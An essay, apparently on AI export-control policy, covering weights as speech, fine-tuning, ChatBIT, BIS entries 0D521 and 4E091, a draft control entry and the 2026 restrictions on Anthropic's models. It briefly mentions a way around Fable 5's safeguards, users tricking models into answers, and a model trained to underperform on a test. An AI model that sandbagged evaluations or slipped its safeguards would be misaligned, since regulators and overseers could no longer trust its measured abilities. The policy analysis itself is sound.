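The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in January 2025 not to control published weights. It judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being, citing safety research by small groups and translation tools built by small companies. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that American agencies have declined to impose substantial ones for this reason. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires officials to consider whether a technology is being developed abroad, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would limit its spread, which is hard to do once a model is on the internet.

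### Are weights speech?

An American control on publishing weights could also face a constitutional challenge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of Snuffle, an encryption program he had written as a graduate student, and discuss it at conferences. American rules required an export licence, and Bernstein sued on the grounds that this restrained speech in advance. A district court ruled in 1996 that source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found the licensing scheme for encryption source code unconstitutional. The panel's opinion is not a binding precedent, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case before more judges. The government then relaxed the encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place.

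Mark and Scher (2025) favour restrictions on releasing dangerous models and argue in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms in readable code and discuss them with one another, as Bernstein did with his encryption algorithm, Snuffle. Nobody discusses trillions of weights one by one, and the weights instruct a machine. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. That overstates the ruling, because the panel expressly gave no opinion on object code.

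There are reasonable arguments for treating model weights as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court remarked that a novel written in object code would be as much speech as one written in English. Mark and Scher also acknowledge the argument that a language model's function is to produce expression, so a court can't neatly separate what the model does from what it expresses. Researchers also publish weights so that others can examine them and repeat experiments, much as Bernstein wanted to do with his program.

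Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a third appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's interest in regulating it. The *Corley* court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted the program's function. A licence requirement for weights could survive on similar grounds, especially if it had clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. The *Bernstein* panel had rejected the encryption rules partly because they gave officials too much discretion.

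Spyware companies had little use for free-speech arguments because they sold their products privately to governments and did not want to publish them. A developer that releases its weights to everyone has a much stronger claim to be communicating with the public. The free-speech objection is therefore strongest for open-weight models and weakest for a private sale to a foreign defence ministry.

### Fine-tuning for military work

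Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples. A military laboratory preparing a general model for intelligence work might collect old reports, questions with approved answers, and labelled images, then train the model on them until it answers in the form analysts need. The laboratory could also connect the model to its databases and write standing instructions for it without changing its weights.

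Fine-tuning doesn't require a new copy of every weight. Low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2021, keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional numbers. A model stores most of its weights in large tables called matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, the method learns a matrix B with d rows and r columns and a matrix A with r rows and k columns, where r is small. The adapted model uses W + BA in place of W.

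If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W contains about 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues tried the method on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. Each adapted version needed an extra file of about 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model.

In a military project, the small file that fine-tuning can produce may be the only part of the model with a clearly military purpose, so the "specially designed" test suits it well. Whether export controls apply to it depends on who makes it. An American contractor that trains such a file for a foreign army could need a licence to export it, even though the file is small enough to send from a phone. If the army downloads a model and fine-tunes it at home, nothing specially designed for military use has left the United States. With a hosted model, the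 provider usually keeps the fine-tuned version on its own servers and can check the training examples that the customer uploads.

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six researchers working in China who had adapted Llama 2, a model whose weights the American company Meta had released, into a system called ChatBIT. The researchers came from three institutions, two of which were under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. They started from the version with 13 billion weights and intended ChatBIT to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

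The military value of ChatBIT is doubtful. The researchers reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but didn't say how they measured this or whether the army had put the system into service. Joelle Pineau, then Meta's vice-president for AI research, noted that they had used only 100,000 military dialogues and questioned how much this could achieve. The case is better evidence of how easily a military laboratory can obtain and adapt a published model than of what it gains by doing so.

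Meta's terms forbade military use, and the company called any use by the Chinese army unauthorised, but it could not withdraw the weights. A few days after the Reuters report, Meta said it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama, and later extended this permission to several allied governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not respond by controlling published models. Its January 2025 rule, which it never enforced, even exempted a limited amount of further training of such models. Chinese companies have since released strong open-weight models of their own, so a similar project today would have little need for Llama.

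### Where the spyware precedent fits

The spyware precedent fits best when a company sells closed weights to a foreign ministry for use on the ministry's own computers. The seller knows the customer, the contract can state the purpose, and any military training data helps show what the company designed the model for. A licence requirement would also let prosecutors bring the kind of case they brought against FinFisher's managers. But once the ministry has the weights, the seller has less influence than a spyware vendor, because the model will keep working without updates. Officials would have to judge the customer correctly before delivery, whereas Italy was able to stop Hacking Team's future support by revoking the company's authorisation.

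Customers of hosted models depend on the vendor even more than spyware customers do. But individual licensing would not work for hosted models, because no government could examine millions of customers one at a time. A government would have to license only the riskiest customers or rely on providers to screen customers. Almost none of the precedent applies to published weights, because the customers are unknown, they don't need the developer, and the law exempts the weights.

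Indirect controls like the 2013 entries, which covered the tools around the spyware, might seem more promising. Weights don't depend on any comparable product from their developer, but they do need chips to run on. Like intensifier tubes, chips are expensive to make, easy to count and visible to customs. Hickey considers computing power the most promising of a model's main inputs for telling civilian from military development, although the same chips serve both. Cremean writes that American controls on AI have also concentrated on hardware, but thinks their benefits are limited.

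Chip controls can make it harder to train a leading model or to run one for thousands of analysts. They would do little to stop a project the size of ChatBIT, because a compressed model with 13 billion weights can run on a single gaming graphics card.

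## Writing a control list entry for an AI capability

To restrict military models that are too small for chip controls to stop, a government has to describe the models, or the software used to make them, on a control list. The United States has tried this in two ways. In January 2020 BIS listed a type of AI software by its functions, and in January 2025 it listed model weights by the amount of computation used to train them. Neither entry has any effect today.

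### Software for analysing satellite images

The 2020 entry, ECCN 0D521, concerned a central ISTAR task, finding objects in pictures taken from above. It applied to software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model that scans an image with small filters, to analyse geospatial images and point clouds. A point cloud is a set of measured points that together describe a surface, such as a laser scan of terrain. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022), the software needed a licence only if it did all of the following:

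1. It gave users a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative samples of whatever they were looking for.
2. It made the positive samples more alike by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the network on both sets of samples to detect the object.
4. It used the trained network to find the object in other images, by matching "rotational patterns".

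BIS used a procedure it had created in 2012 for items that no existing entry describes but that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. The procedure let BIS impose the licence requirement for every country except Canada on the day of publication and invite comments afterwards.

Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, called 0D521 the first dual-use control explicitly for a kind of AI software. BIS had not defined the control's terms or explained the security problem. "Geospatial" might mean only satellite and aerial pictures, or also include a car's laser scans, rooftop security cameras and phone videos with location data. The deemed export rule also applied, so a company in the United States could need a licence to show a foreign employee source code that the employee had written.

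According to Akin Gump, officials usually find candidates for this procedure when a company asks them to classify a new product. The four criteria are oddly precise, which suggests that they describe one particular product.

Aitel, the founder of the security company Immunity, objected in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* that the entry contained no numbers. He pointed out that a chip entry can set a limit in nanometres, which leaves exporters nothing to interpret. He also thought the first three criteria described almost any machine-learning project, and that the same code might analyse medical scans or game images without needing a licence.

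A cumulative entry needs only one distinctive criterion to exclude most products, so the generic criteria did little harm. But the distinctive criterion, the fourth, was also the vaguest. If matching rotational patterns meant recognising an object from different angles, a great deal of image-recognition software met that criterion.

The entry also covered the training software but not the finished network, the product an intelligence analyst would most want, because a finished network has no interface for collecting samples. A company could train a network in the United States to find missile launchers and send only the network abroad without needing a licence under 0D521. The 2013 entries likewise covered the tools around spyware but not the spyware itself. However, a spyware customer needed those tools, whereas a finished network works without the software that trained it.

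The entry also became outdated quickly because it named a type of network. In October 2020, researchers at Google showed that transformers, the design behind large language models, could match the best convolutional networks at classifying images. Software for training a transformer to find tanks would have fallen outside 0D521, however well it worked.

### What happened to the Wassenaar proposal

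BIS could keep a temporary entry of this kind for a year and extend it twice, if the United States had proposed the same control to the relevant international regime. The United States sent its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year. The members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2021 they had too little time to discuss the proposal. BIS extended the entry in January 2021 and again in January 2022. A third extension would have required the under secretary in charge of BIS to find that it served national security or foreign policy. The software would become EAR99, the lowest level of control, on 6 January 2023 unless BIS extended the entry again or moved the software to another one.

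That appears to be what happened. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the table of these temporary entries, showed the 2023 date and recorded no amendment after January 2022. The table also still lists an epoxy resin whose date passed in November 2016, so an item can be listed there without its control being in force.

If the Wassenaar members had adopted the American proposal, BIS would normally have given the software a permanent ECCN. They probably never did, so the only known attempt to put this ISTAR task on the shared list took three years and apparently produced no lasting control. Because the members deliberate in confidence, outsiders can't tell whether one of them blocked the proposal or the United States gave up on it.

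### A threshold of 10^26 operations

The second entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of AI models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations, unless the developer had published the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security used training computation as a proxy for ability. It reasoned that models below the threshold were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models, which would exceed the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

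This gave exporters the number that Aitel had wanted. Developers set a computing budget before they start training, so they could know in advance whether a model would need a licence. BIS also explained how to count the operations. For each piece of training data, a simple network with N weights needs about 2N operations to produce an answer and 4N to calculate the corrections to its weights, so training on D pieces of data takes about 6ND operations. A language model with 500 billion weights, trained on 30 trillion words and word fragments, would need 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25, operations, which is just under the threshold. Training it on 35 trillion would put it just over.

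The count included fine-tuning but not data collection. Another rule covered distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of another. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data from a single model, the exporter had to add the operations used to generate the data. If that model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter had to add the operations used to train it too. A small model trained with 10^25 operations, mostly on the answers of a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, would thus have counted as more than 2.1 × 10^26. The rule closed a loophole, but a company that distilled a competitor's model would seldom know how many operations that model's training took, because leading developers usually keep the number secret.

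BIS would have presumed against granting licences for most of the world. It created an exception, with security conditions, for 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan. It also moved away from its 2015 approach to intrusion software by exempting most foreign employees of American and allied companies from the deemed export rule.

The exclusions for open-weight models were more complicated:

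- Published weights needed no licence.
- A model derived from published weights needed one only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. BIS's explanation of the rule gave the first number as 2 × 10^25, so the two parts of the document disagreed.
- A closed model needed no licence if it had taken fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, using the most efficient published methods. This was the reference figure.

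The last exclusion meant that the threshold could rise. If someone had published a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with fewer operations would have been exempt, since a hostile buyer could download the published one instead.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the 2025 rule, but that month the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce it. BIS has since confirmed that it never did, so there are no licences, refusals or prosecutions to study. It formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access to computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests by industry and American allies about the 2025 rule as a whole, which also restricted chips, so the removal is weak evidence against the threshold itself.

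### Why the number aged

Better evidence came two weeks later, on 4 December 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI, and some used far fewer operations than that. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that his figure includes the later stages of training.

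If 4E091 had still been in force, Anthropic could have sent the weights of most of its 2026 models abroad without a licence under that entry. The entry might still have covered its largest and best models, if they exceeded the compute threshold. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a compute threshold would most restrict companies that need more computation to reach the same level of capability, which has no obvious security benefit.

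BIS claimed only that more computation improves a model if its design stays the same, and it promised to consider other measures. But designs change, and if training became three times as efficient each year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. The Wassenaar list's limits on ordinary computers are easier to maintain because they only need to rise. A limit on training computation has to fall as methods improve, but the spread of open-weight models is a reason to raise it.

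Since June 2026 Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute for laws regulating large AI developers, and McCandlish wants such laws to consider a model's abilities as well. These domestic safety laws would require developers above the threshold to take precautions. An export control would require them to get permission before delivering their products, so lowering the threshold would cost developers much more than it would under a safety law.

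Even a threshold of 10^25 operations would be far too high to cover the models needed for much ISTAR work. ChatBIT was built on the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, which Meta trained on about 2 trillion words and word fragments. By BIS's formula, that training took roughly 1.6 × 10^23 operations, less than one six-hundredth of the 2025 threshold. A specialised network that only finds aircraft in satellite pictures can be even smaller.

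### Testing what a model can do

An entry could instead require a licence once a model performs a specified task well enough. The list already controls image intensifier tubes by performance, and 4E091 did so in a limited way by comparing models with the best published model using "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". A test of military image analysis would measure the capability that worries the government, and it would apply equally to a huge general model and a small specialised one.

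A model's test score is much less stable than a night-vision tube's. It depends on the instructions and tools the tester provides, so two honest exporters could classify the same model differently. A dishonest exporter could train the model to score low on the test and tell the customer how to reverse this. The customer can also improve the model after delivery, whereas few buyers can rebuild a tube. The developer learns the score only after paying to train the model.

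The test images would have to be secret, or developers could train on them. Officials would therefore need access to the model, or would have to supervise the developer running the test. Licensing offices have no laboratories for testing most of the software they control.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that models' abilities in AI research, which involves long, open-ended tasks, are becoming harder to measure. Finding a missile launcher in a photograph is easier to score, because the launcher is either at the stated position or it isn't. Summarising intelligence or advising a commander is closer to AI research in how hard it is to score.

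Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use it to limit the pace of AI development. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss useful for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers teach a model to solve problems and write code. If a contractor taught a finished model to identify radar sites, the original loss figure would not change.

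### A draft entry for finding military objects

A new entry could combine a military purpose with a performance test and avoid naming any type of network. With illustrative numbers, it might cover software, including model weights, specially designed or modified to find military objects in images taken from above, and having all of the following:

- a. It identifies vehicles, ships, aircraft or missile launchers that the Munitions List describes.
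- b. It finds at least 80% of these objects in the licensing authority's test images, with no more than one false alarm per 100 square kilometres.
- c. It reports each object's position to within 20 metres.

The usual exemption for published software would apply. The table compares this draft with the two American entries and with a version that replaces "specially designed or modified" with the wider test "capable of".

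| Product | 0D521 (2020) | 4E091 (2025) | Draft entry | Draft with "capable of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model that accepts images, closed weights | No | Only above the compute threshold | No | Yes, if it passes the test |
| The same model, fine-tuned on military images | No | Only above the compute threshold | Yes, if it passes the test | Yes, if it passes the test |
| Targeting application that calls a hosted model | No | No, since it contains no weights | Unclear without a further note | Unclear without a further note |
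| Crop-monitoring tool that users can train | Yes, if it has all four functions | No | No | Arguable |

The general model was trained to describe photographs of every kind, so it is not specially designed for military objects even if it finds 90% of them. The "capable of" version would cover it and every competing model of similar quality, so a sale to a foreign hospital would need a licence. The narrower version has a loophole, because a developer could include military images in its general model's training data, advertise the result to defence ministries and argue that it is still a general product. Officials could look at the training data and the advertising, but they would struggle to find a small share of military pictures in an enormous collection, and the developer could easily explain any they found.

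The draft entry works best for the fine-tuned version. A contractor that trains the general model on 50,000 labelled pictures of launchers and radars has clearly modified it for the listed purpose. But the contractor might deliver only a small file of additional weights, which can't find launchers or radars until the customer combines it with the original model. The entry would therefore need a note requiring exporters to test such a file together with the model it modifies.

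If the contractor sent only the labelled pictures, a foreign army could do the training itself. The pictures are not software, so restricting them would require a companion entry for technology, which could also restrict safety testers.

**The targeting application.** This program cuts satellite images into squares, sends them to a hosted model with instructions, converts the answers into coordinates and ranks them. Its purpose is plainly military, but an exporter could argue that it does not meet condition b because the hosted model does the detecting. A note could require the application and model to be tested together, and the application's maker would then need a licence. The model's provider would still not need one, because it has delivered no software. The application might be only a few hundred lines of code, which a coding model could write for the customer in minutes, so refusing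 a licence would accomplish little unless the provider also closed the customer's account.

An agricultural company sells a crop-monitoring program in which users mark a few examples of diseased trees or irrigation equipment and train a network to find more. The draft does not cover the program because nobody designed it to find military objects. Under 0D521 it could have needed a licence, since that entry did not refer to military objects and gave vehicles and houses as examples. A customer could still mark missile launchers instead of trees, so by excluding the program, the draft also leaves out the kind of tool that worried BIS in 2020.

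The draft is therefore a reasonable way to control contractors who adapt models for foreign armies, but it would do little against an army with its own competent programmers. Changing the performance figures would not help, because the problem is who does the final adaptation and where they do it.

### Facial recognition

Some AI functions are easier to describe in a control list entry than others. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann suggests that the Wassenaar members or the EU could add entries for specific sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition. Brockmann would include technical parameters in the software and technology entries so that exporters could classify training data and models more easily.

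Facial recognition suits a control list better than general image analysis. Developers train these systems on labelled faces, and testers can measure how often a system names the wrong person. An entry could also distinguish comparing a face with one stored image, as in passport checks and phone unlocking, from searching for a face among millions, which is more useful to an intelligence service. Police forces and airports buy search systems too, so the entry would still cover many lawful sales, and officials would have to judge each customer. The EU's control on unlisted surveillance items can already apply to some of these products.

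Such an entry would cover only one part of a system that identifies people. Khlaaf and colleagues cite a case in which someone linked camera glasses to a commercial face-search service, which returned web pages about strangers. A foundation model then extracted the strangers' names and jobs from those pages. Governments could list the face-search service, but the model was only reading web pages, which is not a specialised capability.

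Brockmann also wants states to say which military uses of AI they consider most sensitive, such as fully autonomous weapons, and to extend end-use controls to more high-risk customers. No treaty or common standard identifies these uses for licensing officers. Without one, two governments with the same control list entry for facial recognition could reach different decisions on the same sale.

### Personal data as the target

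Khlaaf and colleagues think that entries based on computation or weights focus on the wrong danger. In their view, policymakers chose these measures because they feared that AI would help people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and neglected ISTAR, where armed forces already use AI. They point out that almost no model in 2024 reached 10^26 operations, so the reporting rules then in force exempted the models that armed forces were using. They also cite evidence that developers can reproduce a large model's abilities with much less computation. Anthropic's figures have since added support for this point.

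As an alternative, Khlaaf and colleagues would control training data, which they see as what distinguishes AI from other software. AI's hardware and basic methods are not unusual, and the main ideas behind neural networks date from the 1960s to the 1980s, but a model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data. Commercial developers train foundation models on personal information from websites and data brokers. The same information can help an intelligence service work out who someone is, where they live and whom they know. Khlaaf and colleagues conclude that a commercial model can link data collected for advertising to a military target list.

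Khlaaf and colleagues recommend keeping personal information out of training sets and restricting the flow of sensitive data. A 2024 American executive order limited the transfer of Americans' bulk personal data to countries of concern but did not cover models trained on such data. Khlaaf and colleagues would extend similar restrictions to those models. They also suggest explicit limits on data for AI systems that support particular military functions, such as surveillance, communications, and command and control.

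One clear advantage of the proposal over a control list is that exporters and officials would not have to guess what a customer intends. The information would be missing for everyone, including the government of the developer's own country, which Wassenaar controls do not restrict.

But much ISTAR work doesn't involve personal data. A model can find a missile launcher, follow a ship or recognise a radar signal without anyone's name or address, so the proposal would not affect any of the four products tested above. Where the work does concern individuals, the military can supply the data when it uses the model. An analyst who gives a model 10,000 intercepted messages needs it to understand language, which doesn't require training data about the senders.

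The information a model retains about private individuals is also patchy and often out of date. Researchers have extracted some training data from models, which is a privacy problem, but an intelligence service would usually find it easier and more reliable to buy a current file from a data broker.

The practical difficulties are also considerable. Khlaaf and colleagues define personal information broadly, as anything that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, so a developer that removed all of it would lose much of history, journalism and scientific authorship. They concede that methods for removing information from a trained model are unreliable and can even expose that information. Developers would therefore have to filter the data before training, which would not affect models that people have already downloaded. An export control on any model trained on bulk personal data would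 cover nearly every foundation model, and the same breadth made "capable of" unworkable in the draft entry.

Their suggestion about military data is more promising for export control. Labelled pictures of launchers and radars are rarer than personal information on the web, and a company that sells them knows what they show. American controls on military items may already cover some of them. A licence requirement could delay a foreign army that lacks its own collection, though it could still buy commercial satellite images and pay people to label them.

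## Restricting remote access to a hosted model

A control list entry applies when someone sends a listed item abroad or reveals it to a foreigner. A provider does not obviously do either when a foreign analyst uses its hosted model. American export law can restrict that use only if giving access to the model, or answering the prompt, counts as an export.

### Is access an export?

BIS long considered the remote use of software to be a service, which its rules did not cover. In January 2009 it advised that supplying computing power over the internet is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In 2011 it applied similar reasoning to cloud companies' foreign technicians, and in 2014 it confirmed its position. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, an American company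 could let foreigners use a commercial program on its server without exporting anything, as long as they couldn't download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The three opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026 and companies widely relied on them, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Mayer Brown.

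BIS can revise such opinions, but the wording of the regulations supports the same conclusion. A company exports to a customer abroad only if it sends or takes an item out of the country. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. This means letting a foreign national inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology or code, or exchanging the technology or code with them in speech or writing. BIS explained in 2016 that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release.

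Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* applies these rules to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. According to the essay, it would be a considerable stretch to call an ordinary user's exchange with the model a release, because the user never sees its weights, architecture or source code. Access by an Anthropic employee who works directly with the weights probably is a release.

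The government could reply that access amounts to release, because a customer can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without seeing the weights. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code, which engineers can laboriously do even though the deemed export rule doesn't cover object code. This is a good reading of the rule's text but less persuasive as policy, because a company that distils a leading model may avoid a great deal of research and computing.

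### Answers as controlled technology

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that a single answer from a model might be controlled technology. An American engineer who emails a foreign army instructions for building a missile guidance system is exporting technology, and the instructions are just as useful if a model wrote them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers such answers. On this view, the company that runs the model is the exporter, since it decides who gets access and the user is the recipient. Civil penalties don't depend on fault, so the company could be liable even if the user had tricked the model into answering.

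The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers by asking plain questions, without tricks, about several categories of military equipment covered by the State Department's arms export rules. Every model produced information in at least one category that would probably need an export licence. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so some may have been wrong.

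The exemption for published information would cover many of a model's answers, because models learn largely from public web pages. But a model can also combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and sending those instructions privately to one customer does not publish them.

A provider would find it very hard to check each of a model's answers for compliance with export law. Experts can take hours to classify a piece of technical information, and the licensing rules also depend on who receives it and where. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia. Refusing every question about aerospace, electronics or advanced manufacturing would avoid the problem but make the model useless to many civilian engineers.

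The theory has a more basic weakness for ISTAR, where a model's output is usually information about an adversary rather than a product and so falls outside the legal definition of technology. Advice on improving a radar fits that definition, but a summary of intercepted phone calls or the position of a launcher in a photograph doesn't. The theory could therefore apply to a model that helps an army build a targeting system, but would rarely apply to one that does an intelligence analyst's work.

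### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government before new models are released. The order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 itself was more tightly restricted. An American company then told officials that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

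On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specified transactions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide" or giving access to any foreign person, wherever located. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the regulations, foreign persons included Anthropic's own foreign employees, but not American citizens, permanent residents or companies incorporated in the United States.

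Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night because it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the reported weakness narrow and said that other public models could do the same things without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

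Company engineers met Commerce officials on 15 June and negotiations continued for two weeks. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The approved organisations operated or defended American critical infrastructure. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, and that Fable 5 remained restricted.

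Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had added new safeguards. He cited BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

BIS withdrew its 2015 draft rule on intrusion software after public comments, before anyone had to comply. The public had no chance to comment on the 2026 order before it took effect, and customers lost access to the models within hours. Lutnick was able to reverse the order in 18 days, without the consent of 41 other governments.

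### A rule about some countries, an order about all of them

Lutnick relied partly on section 744.22 of the EAR, the closest thing in American dual-use law to a control on ISTAR. It requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR, listed or not, if the exporter knows that the item is for a military-intelligence end use or end user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The end users are the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of those countries' armed forces. BIS can also tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to such users.

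Lutnick wrote that he feared military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But his order applied equally to a Canadian programmer, a French hospital and a Chinese intelligence officer. He also didn't explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible, as the Harvard essay points out.

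Such a broad restriction turns a rule about named countries into a worldwide ban, which makes the list of countries pointless. A possible justification is that anyone with an account can pass answers on, so a customer in Brazil could be acting for an intelligence service in a listed country, but the same is true of almost any software. BIS normally uses is-informed letters more narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes earlier letters that required licences for chip sales to specific Chinese customers, often as a first step towards a public rule.

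Section 744.6 of the regulations would have suited a hosted service better. It requires Americans to get a licence before knowingly performing a service for a military-intelligence organisation in the same countries, even if they export nothing. Officials could use it against an identified customer without deciding whether a prompt is an export, but it could not have supported a ban on every foreigner.

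### The legal challenge and the government's defence

Lutnick also cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power before. On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether he had followed the consultation and public notice process in the same section of the act. They also asked for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, could do the same things (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

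Mayer Brown also points out that the letter did not name any item for which the models were "required", a test that technology must meet to be controlled. The firm believes this was the first time the Commerce Department treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

The government justifies the order mainly by the danger the models pose. Mayer Brown, though critical of the order, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the decision followed an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He indicated that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department, does such assessments. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that is-informed letters don't need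 the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. A serious flaw in a model's safeguards could spread within hours, so the government needs some power to act before consulting, but that doesn't settle whether this statute provides it. The evaluation would also be more persuasive if the government had published it.

Kessler added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. On the day of the partial relief, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request, and officials cleared a wider launch in early July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but calls on Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory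 disclosure and court review. Anthropic has also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

One customer sued to have the order cancelled. Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company with developers in Canada, filed the case in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers and that neither the statute nor the regulations supported treating access as a release. The case was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. The withdrawal gave the government a good argument that there was nothing left to decide, though American courts sometimes hear such a case if the government could easily repeat what it did.

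Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which was also pending at the end of June and would allow BIS to regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes propose bills to confirm a power an agency may already have. Sanctions law would be an uncertain substitute. The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under an emergency powers act, but that act exempts "informational materials", which may include a model's answers.

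### Controlling access through the chips

On 19 November 2026 BIS began restricting some remote use through a new rule on the chips in data centres, without deciding whether remote access is itself an export. Sending a chip abroad is plainly an export, so BIS can make the licence depend on who will use the chip remotely. The rule also removed the old entry for model weights.

Chinese companies already needed a licence to obtain advanced American chips outside China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement depended on where the buyer or its ultimate parent company was headquartered. But a Chinese company could rent the same chips from a data centre in Malaysia. The new section 744.24 requires a licence for chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a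 large amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and their subsidiaries. BIS will decide applications case by case.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's 2022 H100 chip has a total processing performance of about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. BIS adds together linked data centres that operate as one, so companies can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among them.

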